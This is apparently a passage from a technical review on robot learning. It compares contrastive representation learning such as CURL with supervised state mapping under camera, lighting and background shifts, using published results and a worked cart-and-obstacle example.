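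Both regression targets depend on the camera. If z₁ and z₂ were identical, g(z₁) − g(z₂) would be zero, so the pose loss could not reach zero for two different cameras. Bounding boxes also move across the image when the camera moves. These losses are compatible with the contrastive loss because the contrastive loss applies to the output of a further small network, which can discard the camera's pose while the encoder keeps it. The policy acts on the encoder's own features, which do not have to match a predefined space or be fully invariant. The pose loss is meant to train the encoder to identify a change of camera, so that it is less likely to mistake it for a change of state.

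The team tested each method in 20 real-robot trials at different strengths of visual change. Averaged over changes of angle, lighting and clutter, the full method's success rate was about 40 percentage points higher than that of plain imitation. Adding the supervised losses to the contrastive one raised success by 25 points with new camera angles and by 32.5 points with distractor objects. With the supervised losses alone, the robot succeeded in only about 10 to 15% of trials.

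With 20 trials, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 11 points. The 29-point gain is large enough to take seriously, but the reported 7-point gain from adding real static scenes is much less certain.

The poor result for the supervised losses alone is weak evidence against supervised mapping, because both losses train the encoder to retain information about the camera. A fairer test would have been to predict the objects' positions relative to the table, which stay the same when the camera moves, and give those predictions to the policy.

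The combined losses also made better use of existing data. The team added about 2,000 recordings from DROID, a public collection of robot demonstrations. The success rate from new angles was 0.20 with ordinary imitation and 0.60 with the contrastive and supervised losses on one task, and rose from 0.30 to 0.70 on another, although DROID has only two camera perspectives for each state. More varied static images helped as well. With 10,000 scenes, increasing the variations of each state from five to twenty raised the success rate from new angles from 0.38 to 0.48.

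### ReCoRe: depth prediction in a contrastive world model

*ReCoRe* (Poudel, Pandya and colleagues, 2023) adds both a contrastive and a supervised loss to the reinforcement learning agent DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3, and uses CURL as a baseline. The contrastive part closely follows CURL, with InfoNCE, the bilinear score and a slowly updated key encoder, but its image edits also include colour changes, blur and blacked-out patches. The supervised part predicts a depth map from the world model's state. Changing an image's colours doesn't change the distances in the scene, so the target stays the same. ReCoRe needs depth images only during training.

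The agents learned to drive a simulated wheeled robot to a given location. They trained in five home scenes and were tested in three others, where the objects had unfamiliar textures. The layouts were also new, so this isn't a pure observation shift. The table gives average success rates.

| Agent | After 100,000 steps | After 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| ReCoRe, with both losses | 36.0% | 59.7% |
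| Without depth prediction | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Without the contrastive loss or image edits | 1.3% | 5.0% |
| Without the contrastive loss, with image edits | 4.9% | 22.1% |
| With image reconstruction instead of depth | 12.4% | 19.2% |
| CURL | 4.7% | 31.4% |
| RAD | 0.5% | 36.3% |
| DreamerV2 with a pretrained vision network | 37.1% | 50.0% |

The two losses together did far better than either alone. Depth, which leaves out textures, also did far better as a target than image reconstruction.

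The near-total failure without depth prediction is surprising because CURL uses almost the same contrastive loss and reached 31.4%. Poudel and colleagues point out that CURL's critic helps train its encoder, while DreamerV2 trains its policy separately. They describe the failure as a collapse of the features. Negative examples should stop the encoder from giving every image the same output, so the information was probably lost at a later stage. The contrastive loss applies to the encoder's output, but the policy acts on the world model's state, and another part of the training favours states that the model can predict without the current image. Depth prediction forces the state to keep the scene's geometry. CoRe instead avoids the problem by applying its contrastive loss to predictions made from the recurrent state.

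ReCoRe and CoRe also treat negatives differently. *Contrastive Unsupervised Learning of World Model with Invariant Causal Features* (Poudel, Pandya and Cipolla, 2022), an earlier version of ReCoRe, used only every fifth frame of an episode so that neighbouring negatives would look less alike. Srivastava and colleagues, however, credited CoRe's success to neighbouring negatives that were hard to tell apart. The tasks and networks differ too much to show which choice is better.

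ReCoRe also beat CURL in 3D scans of real buildings, succeeding in 71.9% of trials compared with CURL's 36.7%. The DeepMind Control Suite provided no depth images, so ReCoRe predicted segmentation there instead of depth. In twelve comparisons, all in clean scenes, this version beat CURL's published scores eight times. None of these agents acted on a predicted depth map or segmentation map, so ReCoRe is evidence for adding supervised losses to contrastive learning, not for replacing contrastive learning with them.

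### CURL beside supervised mapping

A search for studies that ran CURL beside state regression, a standard rendering or distillation under one protocol found only one, and it didn't test observation shift. Chen and Rojas (2024), in *TraKDis*, trained simulated robots to fold cloth. Their method has three stages:

1. Train a teacher on the true coordinates of the cloth's four corners, using 8,000 episodes from a hand-written expert program and then further practice.
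2. Train a network to estimate those coordinates from a 32×32-pixel image.
3. Copy the teacher's weights into a student that receives the estimates, and train the student to imitate the teacher's actions.

The table gives average performance, where 0 means no progress and 1 is optimal.

| Task | Teacher, true coordinates | TraKDis | Same type of policy, images only | CURL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold in half | 0.740 | 0.583 | 0.305 | 0.139 |
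| Fold diagonally, one corner pinned | 0.902 | 0.916 | 0.469 | 0.670 |
| Fold diagonally, nothing pinned | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.512 | 0.827 |

TraKDis leads CURL by between 0.117 and 0.444, but the comparison is uneven. TraKDis had expert data and a policy network with about 40 million parameters, while CURL learned by trial and error with 16 million. The column for the same type of policy without the coordinate estimates is a more informative comparison, and it suggests the mapping helped a great deal.

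Cloth is also a hard case for supervised mapping, because folding hides parts of it. *SoftGym* (2020), the benchmark that supplied these tasks, warns that an agent can't always infer an accurate low-dimensional state from images. That may be why TraKDis fell well short of its teacher when folding the cloth in half but matched it on the diagonal folds.

There is better evidence on how supervised mapping compares with learning from reward. *One Phase Is Enough* (Marangola, Bronars and colleagues, 2026) compared a student that copied a privileged teacher's actions with DRIFT, a policy trained directly on images by reinforcement learning. Both used the same policy architecture, the same frozen DINOv3 vision network (a successor to DINOv2) and the same amount of computing, including the teacher's training. In training conditions, DRIFT's average success rate was only 8.6% higher than the student's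 in relative terms. Under shifts, the student lost about 42% of its success rate and DRIFT lost 14%.

DRIFT also did much better than the student on a real robot arm. It inserted a peg in 66.7% of trials, compared with 23.3% for the student, and pushed a block into place in 76.7%, compared with 30.0%. Both policies always picked up the cube they had trained on, but with four unfamiliar objects, DRIFT averaged 88.8% and the student 50.0%.

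Only part of this concerns observation shift, because the simulation average combines viewpoint changes with heavier objects, new starting positions and sudden pushes on the gripper. A policy that has learned from its own mistakes might recover better from a push without having a more invariant representation.

DRIFT's success also seems to conflict with Acar and colleagues' result, in which an agent trained with random cameras and no teacher never succeeded. That agent probably failed because it had to learn visual features from scratch, with a reward only for completing the task. DRIFT started from a pretrained vision network, trained in 1,024 simulated environments at once and had a critic with access to the simulator's state. *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026) reports that copying a teacher can match direct training on moderately difficult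 tasks but falls behind on harder ones.

### A worked choice: an unlisted background

Suppose an engineer has a simulator of the cart and renders every position in front of the grey wall, the bricks and the forest, but doesn't think of the beach. The engineer can use the renderings as positive pairs for contrastive learning or label them with positions for supervised mapping. Neither use constrains the encoder's output on the four beach images, so neither method has an advantage in principle.

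The engineer can detect the problem more easily with supervised mapping than with contrastive learning. Suppose the contrastive encoder gives the four beach images four new codes, which the policy has never received. On a batch of beach images alone, with 16 negatives, CURL's loss is about 1.61, the lowest possible for images that differ only in position, even though the policy pushes the cart in arbitrary directions. To find the fault, the engineer would have to compare images that show the cart in the same position against different backgrounds, or run the policy. With supervised mapping, one labelled beach image can be enough to reveal the error.

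A contrastive loss failed in this way in an experiment with a simulated aircraft. In *Synthesizing Adversarial Visual Scenarios for Model-Based Robotic Control* (2022), a network trained on daytime images estimated the aircraft's distance and angle from the runway's centre line, and a standard controller used the estimates to steer. Adding CURL's contrastive loss gave the best results on images similar to the training images but didn't help at night, because the loss relied on edits to contrast, brightness and sharpness that didn't produce anything like a night scene.

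The paper's own method generated images that made the controller perform badly and added them to the training set. At night, this lowered control cost by 36.2% compared with ordinary image edits. However, the image-generating network had already trained on night scenes, so night was not entirely new to the system as a whole.

For the cart, supervised mapping is the better choice. The simulator generates the labels automatically, the policy needs only the position, and the error is easy to measure. Once the engineer discovers the beach, adding it to the renderings takes the same work with either method.

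### The same choice with a moving obstacle

Now suppose an obstacle between positions 2 and 3 blocks the track with probability 0.5 at each step. If the cart pushes right from position 2 while the track is blocked, it crashes, loses 10 points of reward and stays where it is. The target still contains only the cart's position.

A policy that knows where the obstacle is can wait for a gap. With a discount factor of 0.9, its return V from position 2, averaged over the two positions of the obstacle, satisfies

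V = 0.5 × (0.9 × 10) + 0.5 × 0.9V,

which gives V = 8.2. A policy that receives only the cart's position has to choose without knowing whether the way is clear. Always pushing gives

V = 0.5 × (0.9 × 10) + 0.5 × (−10 + 0.9V),

or V = −0.9. Its best option is never to cross, for a return of 0. The mapping may still be perfect, with no error on any image, and the bound on the cost of mapping errors would then be zero as well. That bound compares the policy only with one that receives the exact target, which has the same blind spot.

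If the target omits an obstacle that the simulator includes, the agent earns a poor return in training, so the engineer can notice the omission and add the obstacle to the target. An obstacle that is also missing from the simulator goes unnoticed until the agent crashes into it.

Contrastive learning handles this omission better. Suppose the pairs have repainted backgrounds but show the obstacle in the same place. A code that records only position again has a loss of about 1.61. A code that also records the obstacle matches two negatives on average instead of four, which lowers the loss to log 3, or 1.10. Training therefore favors recording the obstacle even though nobody listed it. The encoder could still miss a small obstacle and record larger features instead. The obstacle could also disappear from the code if the engineer adds and removes objects at random within pairs to make the encoder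 ignore clutter, as Yang and colleagues do with distractors.

*Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (2026) describes a robot whose policy acts on object states estimated by a pretrained detector. When a person's hand entered the scene, the policy still completed its task, while a vision-language-action model that acted on the images failed. If the detector reports only the objects to be handled, the policy can't react to the hand. Ignoring the hand makes the policy more robust when the hand is out of the way, but is dangerous when the hand is in the robot's path.

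An engineer who doubts that the list is complete could give the policy both the estimated position and a contrastive code. As with RCAN's use of the original image, this could bring back irrelevant details along with the obstacle. Even if the code records the obstacle perfectly, the policy would still have to train with the obstacle present, because it would not learn to wait for a gap without losing reward in crashes.
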